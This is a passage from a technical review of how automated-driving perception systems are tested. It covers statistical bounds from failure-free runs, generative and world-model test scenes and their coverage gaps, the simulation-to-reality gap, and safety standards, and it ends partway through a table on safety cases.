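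The same rule applies to distance. Human drivers in the US have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. An automated car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need almost 14 years to drive that far, and 1,000 cars would need about 16 months. A car twice as safe as a human driver would still have a 78% chance of at least one fatal crash over that distance, so the demonstration would usually take much longer. Schallau and colleagues conclude that driving the required billions of miles is not feasible for every new vehicle or software update.

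The 3/n rule assumes that the drives are independent and come from the same mixture of conditions as real use, that the software stays the same, and that the oracle detects every failure. Independence is easy to overestimate. The 113,767 segments in Schallau and colleagues' data come from only 100 simulated drives, each with one randomly chosen kind of weather. If a perception component had passed every segment, n would be 100 for a failure that depends on the weather, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 3%. Treating the segments as independent would incorrectly lower that limit to 0.003%.

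As with perception contracts, a good overall figure can hide failures in low sun. If low sun occurs on 2% of drives, about 6 of 300 random drives will include it. Six successes limit the failure rate in low sun only to 39%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires about 300 independent, successful drives in low sun, so dividing the operating conditions into cells is useful for statistical testing too.

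### Estimating what the tests have not met

Engineers can collect hazardous situations from real roads and test each one instead of driving billions of miles. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough hazards may be too expensive if there are very many rare ones. It would help to know how many hazards have not yet been found.

The Good-Turing estimate, which *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces to wartime work on the Enigma cipher, answers this with a simple count. Let n be the number of scenes observed and f₁ the number of kinds of scene that appeared exactly once. The probability that the next scene is of a new kind is then about

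f₁/n.

If 1,000 scenes include 12 kinds that appeared only once, the estimated probability that the next scene will be of a new kind is 1.2%. This comes from treating each observed scene in turn as the "next" one. Its kind is new to the other 999 only if that kind appeared once, which is true for 12 of the 1,000 scenes.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the quantity being estimated the missing probability mass, which is the total probability of all kinds of scene not in the sample. It can be large even if each unseen kind is very rare. It does not directly measure failure, since a car may handle a new kind of scene well or fail in a familiar one.

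The estimate assumes that scenes are drawn independently from the conditions of real use. A directed search violates this assumption, and so does counting video frames instead of encounters. A fallen tree that the car passes once may appear in 50 frames, so it no longer counts as a kind seen once, and the estimate comes out too low.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the only kinds are "day" and "night", a few dozen drives will probably give an estimate of zero. If kinds differ by the exact position of every car, every scene is unique and the estimate is 100%. The same recordings can produce both figures, so an estimate is meaningful only with its list of kinds.

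One appearance is rarely enough to judge how reliably a network handles a condition. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the Good-Turing estimate to conditions with fewer examples than a minimum set by the engineer. If the minimum is 50 and a suite contains only two examples of snow, snow counts as seen under Good-Turing but is still a blind spot.

Both the 3/n rule and ordinary confidence limits for Good-Turing also require the tester to fix the number of tests in advance. Software that fails on 1% of drives has about a 5% chance of passing any set of 300, so a tester who keeps running sets of 300 on unchanged software will eventually get one that passes and could report only that one. Checking a Good-Turing limit after every test and stopping as soon as it looks good enough causes the same problem.

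In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) remove the need to fix the number of tests in advance. After each test, they compute an upper limit on the probability of a kind of failure not yet seen. All the limits hold at once with a chosen confidence, so the tester can stop at any time. This probability is closer to what a safety engineer needs than the probability of a new kind of scene.

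In recordings of AI coding agents, the new limits were tighter than Good-Turing limits, even those calculated for a single fixed number of tests. The basic method still needs tests drawn independently from the conditions of real use, but an extension allows a different mixture of conditions if the tester knows how it differs from real use. Li, Hays and colleagues did not test it on driving, where that difference is often unknown.

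## Drawing test scenes from generative models and what that leaves untested

A coverage measurement can show that a test suite has no images of a wet road under a low sun, but testers still have to obtain them. Waiting for those conditions is slow, and a renderer such as CARLA needs a three-dimensional model of everything in the scene. A generator trained on photographs or driving videos can produce the images from a description. A test only has to run the generator, unlike a proof, so the generator can be large enough to produce realistic streets.

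### Restyling a picture or replacing its background

Most of these generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to images and the network learns to remove it. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a text prompt and sometimes by a sketch of the layout.

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, use a diffusion model to restyle existing test images in five steps:

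1. A captioning model describes the image, for example as a road with two cars in cloudy weather.
2. A language model picks out what can change without changing the correct output. Here the weather can change, but the cars have to stay.
3. The language model suggests alternatives, such as snow or sunset.
4. It rewrites the whole caption, which avoids contradictions such as a desert covered in snow.
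5. A diffusion model draws the new caption, using the edges in the original image to keep the road and the cars in place.

Since the layout stays the same, testers can reuse the original labels. This is a metamorphic test, like DeepTest's fog filter, but the diffusion model redraws the whole scene instead of overlaying an effect. Earlier GAN-based methods needed separate images and training for each kind of weather, whereas DILLEMA uses ready-made models. Its intended changes are limited to what the caption mentions, so if the caption omits a puddle, the language model can't propose changing it.

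An engineer can also keep one object and replace everything around it. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, cut a car out of a photograph and had a diffusion model paint new surroundings, with prompts that asked for fog, glare, snow and similar conditions. They also steered the generator towards images that the detector gets wrong. If ε is the starting noise and L measures the detector's error, the program repeatedly replaces ε with

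ε + α · ∂L/∂ε,

where α is a small step size. Each step changes the noise in the direction that increases the detector's error.

In 6.58% of the generated images, the detector missed the object, misclassified it or reported something that wasn't there. Both the prompts and the steering favoured failures, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the detector fails on the road. The paper doesn't state how many images the percentage refers to. Five failures among the 76 images in its similarity comparison would give 6.58%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 15%. But the paper also analyses 81 failed car images, which would imply about 1,230 images at the same rate and an interval of 5% to 8%.

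The failures are more useful as clues to what misleads the detector. Many of the images had low contrast or autumn foliage, and the detector sometimes mistook a car for a truck when a strip of road was visible behind its roof. Zarei and colleagues could then change one feature of a scene at a time, and in their examples the failure remained when they changed the car's colour or the season. Automatic explanations worked less well. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a model that can describe images, what might have misled the detector. It suggested a likely misclassification for all but one of the unaltered car images, although the detector had misclassified none of them.

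### Scenes that react to the car

Restyled images don't respond to steering, so they can't replace a closed-loop test. A world model is a generator that predicts how a scene changes as the vehicle acts. NVIDIA describes one in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), trained on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. It works in a loop with a simulator called AlpaSim:

1. The driving software plans a path from the latest camera images.
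2. AlpaSim moves the car along that path and updates the other road users.
3. AlpaSim draws a plain diagram of the view from the car's new position, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles and pedestrians.
4. OmniDreams turns the diagram into realistic images. A text prompt sets the weather and light, and a memory of earlier frames keeps the scene consistent.

The first step of a run also needs a starting image. If the images match the boxes, the boxes give the true position of every road user, so a tester has labels, as in CARLA.

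The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, about half a second of video, and the car follows its planned path until the next batch. At 20 mph it travels 4.8 m in that time. If a pedestrian steps out just after a batch begins, the car can't react until the next one, so an emergency braking test may end in a crash that a real car would avoid.

Image quality falls during a run. NVIDIA measured this with Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares statistics of generated and real videos and is lower when they are more alike. It rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 between 15 and 20 seconds, so a detection failure late in a run may be due to poor image quality. If a tester paints an unusual object, such as an animal, into the starting image but the diagram has no box for it, the two inputs conflict, and the object may move inconsistently or break up. To reduce this problem,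 NVIDIA trained a separate version with some of the boxes removed.

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a similar system that generates both camera and lidar data. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Because Genie 3 was trained on a very wide range of videos, the system can generate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Engineers can control the car's actions, the scene's layout and, through text, the weather and time of day. The announcement gives no figures for how closely the generated data matches real sensor data.

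The British company Wayve trained the generator described in *GAIA-2* (2025) on driving in the UK, the US and Germany. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters and can replay a scene with an added near-collision, different lighting or the camera views of another vehicle. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports the company's statement that early tests closely mirror real driving results, but gives no supporting data. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate such models for safety evaluation.

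### Checking that the scene is valid

A generated test is valid only if the scene could occur and its label is correct. Baresi and colleagues asked people to check 100 restyled driving images. Five people answered each question, and the researchers discarded questions on which fewer than four agreed.

| Were they preserved? | Questions asked | Questions kept | Preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 100 | 93 | 98.9% |
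| Vehicles | 25 | 24 | 100% |
| Pedestrians | 15 | 13 | 84.6% |

The figure for pedestrians is based on 11 out of 13, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 98%. If the two discarded questions also concerned lost pedestrians, the rate in this sample would be 73%. The original images came from SHIFT, a simulated dataset, so the ratings don't show how well the method preserves pedestrians in real street photographs.

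Even if the generator erases only a modest share of pedestrians, those erasures can account for most of the reported misses. For example, if 1,000 restyled images should each contain a pedestrian, but the generator erases the pedestrian from 150 of them and the detector misses 4% of the remaining 850, the test reports 150 + 34 = 184 misses. In 82% of those, the detector was right that nobody was there.

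The study found the same effect with ordinary photographs. People judged 99.7% of a random sample of 300 restyled photographs to be valid, but only 82.7% of a sample that a classifier had misclassified. Testers therefore need to check the failures separately, because the share of valid images in a random sample of all the images overstates the share among the failures.

Baresi and colleagues tested a driving network that labels every pixel in an image. On images restyled by a generative model, its accuracy fell from 99% to 90% for roads and from 97% to 38% for pavements. Nobody had checked that the pavements were still in the same places after restyling. If the generator covers a pavement with snow or extends the road across it, the original label is wrong and the network's answer may be right.

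The people also judged only whether things were present, so a generator that redraws a pedestrian 5 pixels higher would pass their check. In the earlier example, an error of that size placed her at 80 m instead of 60 m.

World models must also be checked for whether the scene responds correctly to the car. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) compared two driving world models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with the better-looking videos followed commanded actions less well. In *WorldLens*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that no existing model did well on everything, and that models with convincing textures often violated physics.

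Recorded driving contains few dangerous actions. Human drivers rarely steer towards a barrier, for example, so a world model has few examples of what the camera would then record. A faulty driving system may steer towards one, so the simulation is least reliable where testing matters most. Oefinger and colleagues propose that developers state the conditions and run length for which their world model is valid, detect when a test leaves them, and show that results within them match real outcomes. They acknowledge that no general method yet exists for defining those conditions and reliably detecting when a test leaves them.

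NVIDIA compared how four driving systems performed on the same 501 scenes in OmniDreams and in NuRec, which reconstructs recorded streets from Gaussian splats. The systems ranked in the same order in both simulators by total collisions and departures from the road. This evidence is limited because NuRec is itself a simulator and the comparison counted only incidents within 4 m of the recorded path. Three of the four systems were also the same network with four, two or one cameras, so most of the order was easy to predict. NVIDIA argues that NuRec is a close substitute for reality near the recorded path. That is plausible, but a generative simulator is most useful away from that path, where this comparison provides no evidence.

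### Requested, realised and valid coverage

A prompt for rain at night may produce a dry road at dusk. Counting prompts would then overstate the coverage. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore keep separate records of what the tester requested, what the generator produced and what is usable as evidence. Let R be the set of cells (combinations of conditions) that the tester requested, A the set that actually appeared, and V the set supported by at least one valid run that isn't a duplicate. The three measures are

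requested-to-realised coverage = |A ∩ R| / |R|,

realised-to-valid coverage = |V| / |A|,

valid coverage = |V ∩ R| / |R|,

where |R| is the number of cells in R and A ∩ R contains the cells in both sets.

Suppose a tester requests 20 cells. The runs contain 15 of them and 5 others. Of the 20 cells in the runs, 12 have valid evidence, 10 of which the tester requested. The three measures are 15/20 = 75%, 12/20 = 60% and 10/20 = 50%. Counting prompts instead would give 100%.

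Cui and colleagues applied their bookkeeping to DriveArena, a simulator that generates camera images. They used two driving networks (UniAD and VAD), six prompts and two run lengths, with 15 routes for each combination, making 360 requests in total. Of these, 304 were fully realised and 56 were partly realised.

| Driving network | Run length | Requests | Fully realised | Partly realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
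| UniAD | 5 s | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| UniAD | 7.5 s | 90 | 58 | 32 |
| VAD | 5 s | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| VAD | 7.5 s | 90 | 72 | 18 |

The share of fully realised requests fell from 97% at 5 seconds to 72% at 7.5 seconds. Fifteen of the 56 partial runs came from one combination, UniAD in ordinary cloudy weather for 7.5 seconds, in which the driving network never responded. This looks more like a software fault than a hard scene. The overall figure of 84% is a share of attempts, whereas the formulas count cells. It also provides little evidence about the weather in the images, because Cui and colleagues didn't separately evaluate how well the images followed their conditioning. They present the result as a test of the bookkeeping and make no claim about realism or safety.

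Other data show why the valid set V matters. Cui and colleagues classified 690 of 1,219 apparently dangerous events from a traffic simulator as artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a disconnected road in the map. When they chose 100 events for coverage alone, 58 were artefacts or otherwise invalid. Their method chose none, but it penalised events already marked as artefacts, so this result depends on those marks being correct. In an audit of 141 events, the labels matched on artefacts but agreed in only 41% of cases overall, with most disagreements about duplicates.

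Cui and colleagues recommend stopping when recent runs add little coverage and few new kinds of failure, and the estimated failure rate is precise enough. In one trial, a simplified version of the rule stopped after 66 runs. Even in a random sample of 66, a failure that affects 1% of runs has a 52% chance of not appearing. The rule also can't detect that a kind of scene is missing if the generator never produces it and the tester didn't request it, because coverage stops growing just as it would if nothing were missing.

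### A missing kind of scene

If an engineer tests a vision network on 100,000 independent, valid scenes from a generator and finds no failures, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.00003. This bound applies only to the generator's scenes. Suppose overturned lorries appear in 0.1% of real driving scenes, the generator never draws one, and the network fails on every scene that contains one. The real failure rate is then at least 0.001, more than 30 times the bound.

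Let P be the distribution of real scenes, G the distribution of generated ones, and F the set of scenes on which the network fails. The test estimates G(F), the probability that a generated scene is in F, but the engineer needs P(F). The difference between them obeys

|P(F) − G(F)| ≤ TV(P, G),

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and G give to any set of scenes. For a list of separate kinds of scene, it is half the sum of the differences:

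| Kind of scene | Real share | Generated share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.050 |
| Wet road | 0.199 | 0.150 | 0.049 |
| Overturned lorry | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |

The sum is 0.100, so the distance is 0.05. If the engineer knew only this distance and the test result, the real failure rate could be as high as 0.00003 + 0.05, or about 5%. This worst case occurs only if the network fails on the scenes that the generator produces too rarely. To support a claim that the real rate is below 0.0001, the engineer would have to show that the distance is also below 0.0001.

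The distance between two distributions of images can't be measured by counting. Comparing the share of each kind of image gives only a lower limit, because two sets can have the same share of wet roads even if the roads look different. Counting individual images fails because practically every image is unique. Two samples of 10,000 real photographs would have no image in common, so the count would give the maximum distance of 1 even though both samples came from the same distribution.

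Another option is to train a classifier to tell real images from generated ones. If it is right with probability a on an equal mixture, the distance is at least 2a − 1. A classifier that does no better than chance has a = 0.5 and gives a lower limit of zero, but a better classifier might still detect a difference. The distance can also be large for harmless reasons. If the generator leaves a faint noise pattern in every image and no real image has it, the distance is 1 whatever the scenes contain.

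### Why more samples and reweighting don't help

Testing a billion generated scenes without a failure would lower the upper bound on G(F), the failure rate on generated scenes, to 0.000000003. The real-world failure rate would still be at least 0.001, because none of the new scenes contains an overturned lorry.

Reweighting corrected the earlier search, which sampled fog too often, because that search also sampled clear weather. But reweighting cannot help if the generator never draws the lorry, because there is no failure to reweight. It also fails when the generator draws the lorry very rarely. If the generator drew it once in 10 million scenes, each lorry scene would have a weight of 0.001/0.0000001 = 10,000, but a sample of 100,000 scenes would have only a 1% chance of containing one. In the other 99% of cases, the corrected failure rate would still be zero.

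A Good-Turing estimate computed from generated scenes applies only to the generator. Suppose a generator can produce 500 kinds of scene, and each has appeared at least twice after 100,000 samples. No kind has appeared exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next sample will be a new kind is zero. This is correct for the generator, but real roads may still contain hundreds of other kinds. The estimate can measure what real recordings have missed, but only if the engineer has recordings to apply it to.

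Generated tests are better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. If the network misses a pedestrian in a valid generated scene, engineers have a specific fault to reproduce and repair, regardless of what other scenes the generative model produces.

### How generators lose rare scenes

Katz and colleagues measured recall for their runway generator. Its counterpart, precision, is the share of generated images that could be real. Suppose a generator's images are all photorealistic but never show roadworks, which appear in 4% of real scenes. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 96%. This omission, called mode dropping, is harder to notice than the mode collapse in the runway example because the images remain varied.

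People viewing generated images can judge only precision, because the images don't show what the model leaves out. The ratings from Baresi and colleagues therefore measure only precision, as do those in *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), for which 15 experts compared videos of 60 scenarios from OmniDreams and four other models. Measuring recall requires real images, and recall barely drops when a model omits a rare kind of image, as the wet-runway example showed.

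Some training methods make mode dropping cheap. Several minimise a quantity of the form

Σ G(x) · ln(G(x)/P(x)),

where x runs over the kinds of scene and P is the distribution that the generator should imitate. A kind that the generator never draws has G(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. Dropping a kind with a share of 0.1% and slightly increasing all the others costs only −ln 0.999, or about 0.001. Drawing something that P never contains makes the sum infinite.

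NVIDIA used a method of this type, distribution-matching distillation, to train OmniDreams to imitate a slower model so that it could run in real time. The fast version had a better FVD than the slower one, 24.8 compared with 26.8. But rare scenes barely affect the overall statistics that FVD compares, so the improvement isn't evidence that the fast version still generates them.

Data cleaning can also remove clips that a tester would want, such as one in which a detector can't decide whether a shape is a pedestrian. NVIDIA discarded clips with very uncertain automatic labels or conflicting predictions, along with clips that had visual faults such as colour fringes, which improves the images. It partly offsets the loss of useful test clips by searching its archive for rare weather, roadworks and pedestrians and giving those clips more weight. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving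 Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 91 studies, lists poor generalisation to underrepresented data among the common problems.

### Errors that the generator and the vision network share

A car maker may train both its generator and its vision network on recordings from the same cars. If those cars never drove on roads with worn markings, the generator tends to draw clean markings and the network has never learned to read worn ones. The tests then leave out scenes that the network can't handle. A gap in the tests that was unrelated to the network's weaknesses would do less harm, because the network might handle the missing scenes anyway.

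Sometimes the generator is more closely connected to the driving model being tested. GAIA-2 can take part of its description of a scene from the internal values of Wayve's own driving model. If the driving model discards a detail, such as a cable lying across the road, that part of the description will lack it too. One of the four systems in NVIDIA's comparison was a driving network built from OmniDreams. It ranked first in both OmniDreams and NuRec, so familiar images don't fully explain its good result, but a developer who had tested it only in OmniDreams couldn't have known that.

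Automatic validity checks can hide failures in the same way. Suppose that 100 valid images show a pedestrian in glare, and that the tested network misses her in 20. A second network, trained on similar data, checks the images first and misses her in the same 20. It discards them as invalid because it finds no pedestrian. The tested network then passes all of the remaining 80, and the report shows no failures. (Even when both networks find her, the tested one may rely on different features in generated images than in real ones, which needs a test of its own.)

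### What can reduce the problem

Engineers can write prompts from the ODD's list of conditions instead of sampling freely, which ensures that they at least request every listed condition, such as snow, tunnels and roadworks. WM-Cov's measures then show which requested conditions the generator failed to produce. But the list may be incomplete, and a generator may produce only a narrow range of scenes for a listed condition. A prompt for low sun might always produce a sunset and never the glare that hides lane markings. Engineers also choose how often each condition is prompted, so they need to reweight any failure rate by how often the conditions occur in real driving.

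Using several generators helps if they miss different things. Suppose each of three generators misses 10% of rare kinds of scene. If the gaps are independent, combining the generators leaves only 0.1% uncovered. But if 8% are absent from all their training videos, combining them leaves at least 8% uncovered. Generators built on different general models, such as Genie and NVIDIA's Cosmos, may share fewer gaps, but both models learned from large video collections, and outsiders cannot easily check how much these overlap. Comparing generators also helps identify artefacts, because a failure that recurs only in one generator's scenes may come from its images.

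Rendered scenes have different gaps. An engineer can place an overturned lorry in CARLA at any distance, with an exact label, even if no training video contains one, but someone must first think of the lorry and model it. If half of a suite of 100,000 scenes comes from CARLA and 2% of those show the lorry, the suite includes 1,000 lorry scenes. The lorry will look less realistic, so a failure may be due to the rendering and a pass may not carry over to real images. NVIDIA has also trained a version of OmniDreams to clean up images from reconstructed streets, which combines measured geometry with learned appearance, but the cleanup could remove a real oddity that resembles an image fault.

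Real rare events are the only direct check on what the generator leaves out. Engineers can exclude recordings of such events from the training data and test whether the generator can produce them. The test should use only a text prompt where possible, because a generator that receives the first frame can copy the unusual object from it. If the generator succeeds on all 50 of 50 randomly chosen events, the 3/n rule limits the share of such events it can't produce to about 6%. NVIDIA held out 5,000 clips, balanced across categories that include snow, roadworks and accident scenes, but they come from the same recordings as the training data and have the same gaps. Waymo can convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulated camera and lidar data, which gives it access to events its own fleet hasn't encountered, although the lidar data are generated and may be wrong.

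Finding an unknown gap takes a lot of real driving. An engineer needs about 3,000 independent real scenes to have a 95% chance of recording at least one example of a kind that makes up 0.1% of scenes. If those scenes are correctly labelled, the engineer can find the failure by running the vision network on them, without a generator. The generator becomes useful afterwards, when the engineer has, for example, one real scene of an overturned lorry and needs a thousand variations of it in different light and weather.

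## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for the road

Almost all the proofs and tests described so far used rendered or generated images, but a car has to work with real ones. The reality gap is the difference between a component's behavior on simulated data and its behavior on real data. An engineer who wants to rely on simulated evidence has to find out whether this gap is large enough to change the conclusion.

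Simulation can mislead engineers in two ways, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, calls false confidence and false alarms. False confidence arises when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and it can put a dangerous car on the road. A false alarm occurs when a system fails only in simulation, which wastes engineers' time.

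### Where the gap comes from

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries test automated driving. They said that simulators get sensor behaviour, materials, reflections, lighting and shadows wrong. Even newer methods such as Gaussian splatting have trouble with materials and reflections.

A simulation can also get the timing wrong. If the real camera and computer take 100 milliseconds longer than the simulated ones, a car at 20 mph travels another 0.9 m before it responds. The extra distance makes no difference on an empty road, but it can turn a near miss into a collision.

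The network may also change before it reaches the car. Developers usually train it on large computers, then convert it for the smaller one in the vehicle. They may store the weights with fewer digits (quantisation), remove connections (pruning) or train a smaller network to imitate the original (distillation). One interviewee reported that converted networks can behave differently. If a detector reports pedestrians only above a confidence of 0.70, it will miss one whose score drops from 0.71 to 0.69. Engineers can easily look for such changes by running both versions on the same images. A proof about the original network doesn't apply to the converted one, so they have to verify the converted network or prove a limit on how far the two outputs can differ.

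### The same drive in simulation and in reality

To find out which part of a simulation causes wrong verdicts, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced the simulated parts one at a time. They used a small model car on indoor tracks and drove the same routes in four ways:

- everything simulated
- a real car that receives simulated sensor data
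- a real car whose real sensor data contain virtual obstacles
- everything real.

The tests covered two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images and was trained on real images recorded in the first room. The other detected obstacles with a lidar-type depth sensor and planned a path around them. A collision or a departure from the track counted as a failure. On an easy track, neither system failed in any of the four settings. The table shows the failures in the harder tests.

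| Test | System | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, mixed sensor data | All real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on and after a bend | Camera | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and after a bend | Lidar | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Lidar | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

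Simulation overstated the camera network's failures in the first room and understated them in the second, so an engineer couldn't correct the results by making them all a little more pessimistic.

The simulated sensor data was a bigger problem than the simulated vehicle. In straight-line tests, the simulated car travelled 0.87 m too far over a real distance of 2.87 m. Using the real car cut the average error to 1 cm, yet the camera network still left the track in all five runs. When the researchers bypassed the lidar system's perception and gave its planner the true obstacle positions, the system completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so its real-world failures came from perception errors that the simulator didn't reproduce.

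The experiment is small, so some of its results could be due to chance. The lidar system's true failure rate could be as low as 16%, in which case even a perfect simulator would show eight passes in a row about a quarter of the time. The simulator's graphics were also plain, and the camera network was not trained on any rendered images. A network trained on rendered images might do better in simulation than on the road. Lambertenghi et al. expect similar problems in full-size cars with industrial simulators, though perhaps to a different degree.

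Mixed testing did best, partly because most of each image was real. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the mixed images in the obstacle tests scored 0.93 against the real ones, compared with 0.21 for fully simulated images. Mixed testing therefore suits tests that add a virtual pedestrian to a real street. It is less useful for weather, because the tester has to either wait for real fog or add artificial fog to the whole image, which brings back the gap between simulated and real images.

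In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 55 of the 235 studies compared their results with a reference that included real elements of the scene, the sensors and the vehicle's control. Five of those 55 used recordings instead of new physical experiments. The reviewers recommend that researchers publish the numbers of false alarms and false passes, and report cases close to the pass mark separately.

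### The right answer for the wrong reason

Agreement between simulated and real outputs can also be a coincidence. Suppose that a network steers correctly in a photograph and in its synthetic copy, but follows the lane markings in one and the edge of the sky in the other. The synthetic tests would then reveal little about how it copes with worn markings. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, measure whether a network relies on the same parts of both images:

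1. Search for the smallest change to the real image that shifts the network's output by a set amount. For steering, the target is 0.1 on the output scale, and the search accepts a change that achieves at least 80% of it.
2. Record how much each pixel changed, and average the changes over a grid of 16 × 16 cells. High values mark the parts of the image that the search altered to move the output.
3. Repeat this for the synthetic image, and compute the mean squared difference between the two maps.
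4. Use another network to label each cell as road, sky, pole and so on. Average the map over each type of object, and compare the averages for the two images.

For example, the average for the road might fall from 0.04 in the real image to 0.02 in the synthetic one, while the average for the sky rises from 0.01 to 0.03. The steering angle could be identical in both, even though the network depends less on the road and more on the sky in the synthetic image.

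The study applied the method to 96 photographs of real streets, each paired with synthetic versions from ten diffusion generators. The generators had been trained to imitate Virtual KITTI, a rendered copy of the same drives. Three vision models processed the images. One predicts steering, one marks the drivable road and one marks lane lines.

If models that give the same output also rely on the same evidence, output agreement should have a strong negative correlation with the difference between the maps. The rank correlations were weak, at +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable road and −0.09 for lane lines. On 60 image pairs from two other scenes, all three were between −0.08 and 0.

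A measure that records only noise would also give weak correlations, so Safaei and colleagues tested the measure on a network with a known fault. They retrained one copy of the steering network to read the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image. The second copy's images also included the patch, but its brightness carried no information, so that copy had to use the road. The researchers then set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network, which meant that comparing outputs could not reveal the fault. The method still found it. The first copy's map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as chance would, compared with 0.7 times for the second. The first copy's maps also differed from the original's 2.1 times as much as the second copy's did.

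This control worked for the steering model, but an equivalent test failed for the other two. A different way of computing the maps gave a similar ranking of mismatches for the drivable road (a correlation of 0.87), but the two methods hardly agreed for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). At least one method must therefore be a poor measure of what the steering and lane-line models rely on, which could explain part of the weak correlation with output agreement.

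The synthetic images were poor substitutes for the real ones. On average, the drivable areas that the model marked in the real and synthetic images had an overlap score of only about 0.45. The study therefore contains relatively few cases in which the outputs match closely, which are the cases that matter most.

Safaei and colleagues also tried to improve the generators. They gave nine of the ten extra training signals, based on outputs for three generators and on the maps for six, and used the tenth as a baseline. None of the nine had a significantly smaller map difference than the baseline. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and an earlier study by the same group, using a simpler adjustment method, had found one.

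A map takes about a second to compute, so engineers can screen thousands of images and examine those where the outputs match but the maps don't. Differing maps are a reason to distrust a pass in simulation, but matching maps are weak evidence for trusting it. Safaei and colleagues state that their method does not determine whether a system is safe.

### How companies use simulated evidence

The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed choose a simulator based on what they are testing. A simulator that is good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for perception, where the results depend on light and sensor effects. Most move from fully simulated tests to tests with the real computer, then the real vehicle, a test track and public roads. They often go back a stage when the software changes.

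The interviewees have no established method for deciding when scenarios are realistic enough or provide enough coverage. Instead, they combine fixed requirements, measured performance, coverage, mileage and engineering judgement. One company releases its system in phases, with a mileage target for each. One interviewee treats certification tests as a minimum and human driving statistics as a higher standard. Teams sometimes accept known limitations because they lack time or equipment.

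Intermittent failures are a particular problem. One tester described critical failures that would not recur under identical conditions, and none of the interviewees had a general solution.

The researchers already knew, or had worked with, seven of the nine participants and didn't inspect the companies' records. The study shows which problems experienced testers recognise but can't show how common those problems are.

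### What standards and rules ask for

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor cable. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned, such as a camera that works as designed but fails to show a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazards and look for unknown ones. When a search finds a new failure, the scenario that caused it becomes known.

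ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, the data used to train and test it, and the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a step below a full ISO standard.) UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the autonomous product as a whole and requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It doesn't prescribe particular road tests or a pass mark.

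Ghalan and colleagues argue that all these standards assume developers can list the ways a component may fail, and that such a list is hardest to make for the end-to-end networks that drive best. The problem is less severe for a separate perception component, because developers can at least list its outputs and the errors each could contain.

According to the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. Under these guidelines, an engineer who has compared simulated and real braking in dry daylight would need a further argument before using the simulator for fog. EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles also requires manufacturers that rely on simulation for approval to show that their tools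 are credible.

A simulator can pass a validation check without providing any evidence about perception. Euro NCAP, a consumer safety programme, accepts virtual tests if the manufacturer validates the model and confirms some results with physical tests, but its procedure allows idealised perception. A car could therefore do well in the virtual tests because its simulated detector never misses a pedestrian, even if the real detector often does.

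### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this car stays in its lane on this highway in fog with at least 100 m of visibility". The developer divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Some companies draw the result as a diagram in goal structuring notation, which links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. A proof, a search and a coverage figure would support different parts:

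| Evidence | Claim it supports | Main assumption | Check that could expose an error |
|---|---|---|---|
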